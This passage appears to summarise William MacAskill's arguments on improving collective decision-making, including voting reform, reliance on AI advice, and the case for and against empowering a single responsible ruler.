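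Improving collective decisions can raise both S and F, because the same institutions deal with weapons, AI and the ownership of space. Many elections, including most of those for the US Congress and the British House of Commons, use plurality voting, in which each voter picks one candidate and gives no information about the others. Under approval voting, people can support every candidate they find acceptable. Countries could also give more decisions to groups of randomly chosen citizens who have time to study a question. MacAskill says that researchers have recommended better methods for decades but that major institutions have hardly used them, because changing how people vote changes who has power. The rules that new global institutions start with may therefore be very hard to replace.

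AI could help people check facts, make forecasts and understand their choices. It could also produce persuasive arguments for false claims faster than anyone can examine them. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, partly because governments are slow to adopt new tools. How much society should rely on the advice depends on whether it is honest, which users will find hardest to judge on the questions where they need the most help.

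Empowering responsible actors could also raise both factors, since the same leaders will make many of the important decisions. It might even be better for one person to make them all. Suppose the future is valuable only if people get five decisions right. If five people each make one decision independently and are each right 60% of the time, they will all be right in about 8% of cases. A single ruler with a 40% chance of getting all five right, who otherwise gets all five wrong, would succeed about five times as often.

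MacAskill accepts this reasoning but thinks there are important arguments against acting on it. Nobody can reliably identify such a ruler in advance, and people who gain power may not use it as they intended. The example also assumes that a failed future is merely worthless. If failure were as bad as success is good, the expected value would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than extinction.

People can support responsible leaders without choosing a single ruler. AI researchers can decide which companies to work for, at least until AI takes over their jobs, and investors, customers, journalists and voters also have some influence. Rich people can give up some of their power. In the Forethought podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. This would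 raise F only if the donors chose people with better judgement than their own, and they would have to use their own judgement to choose them.
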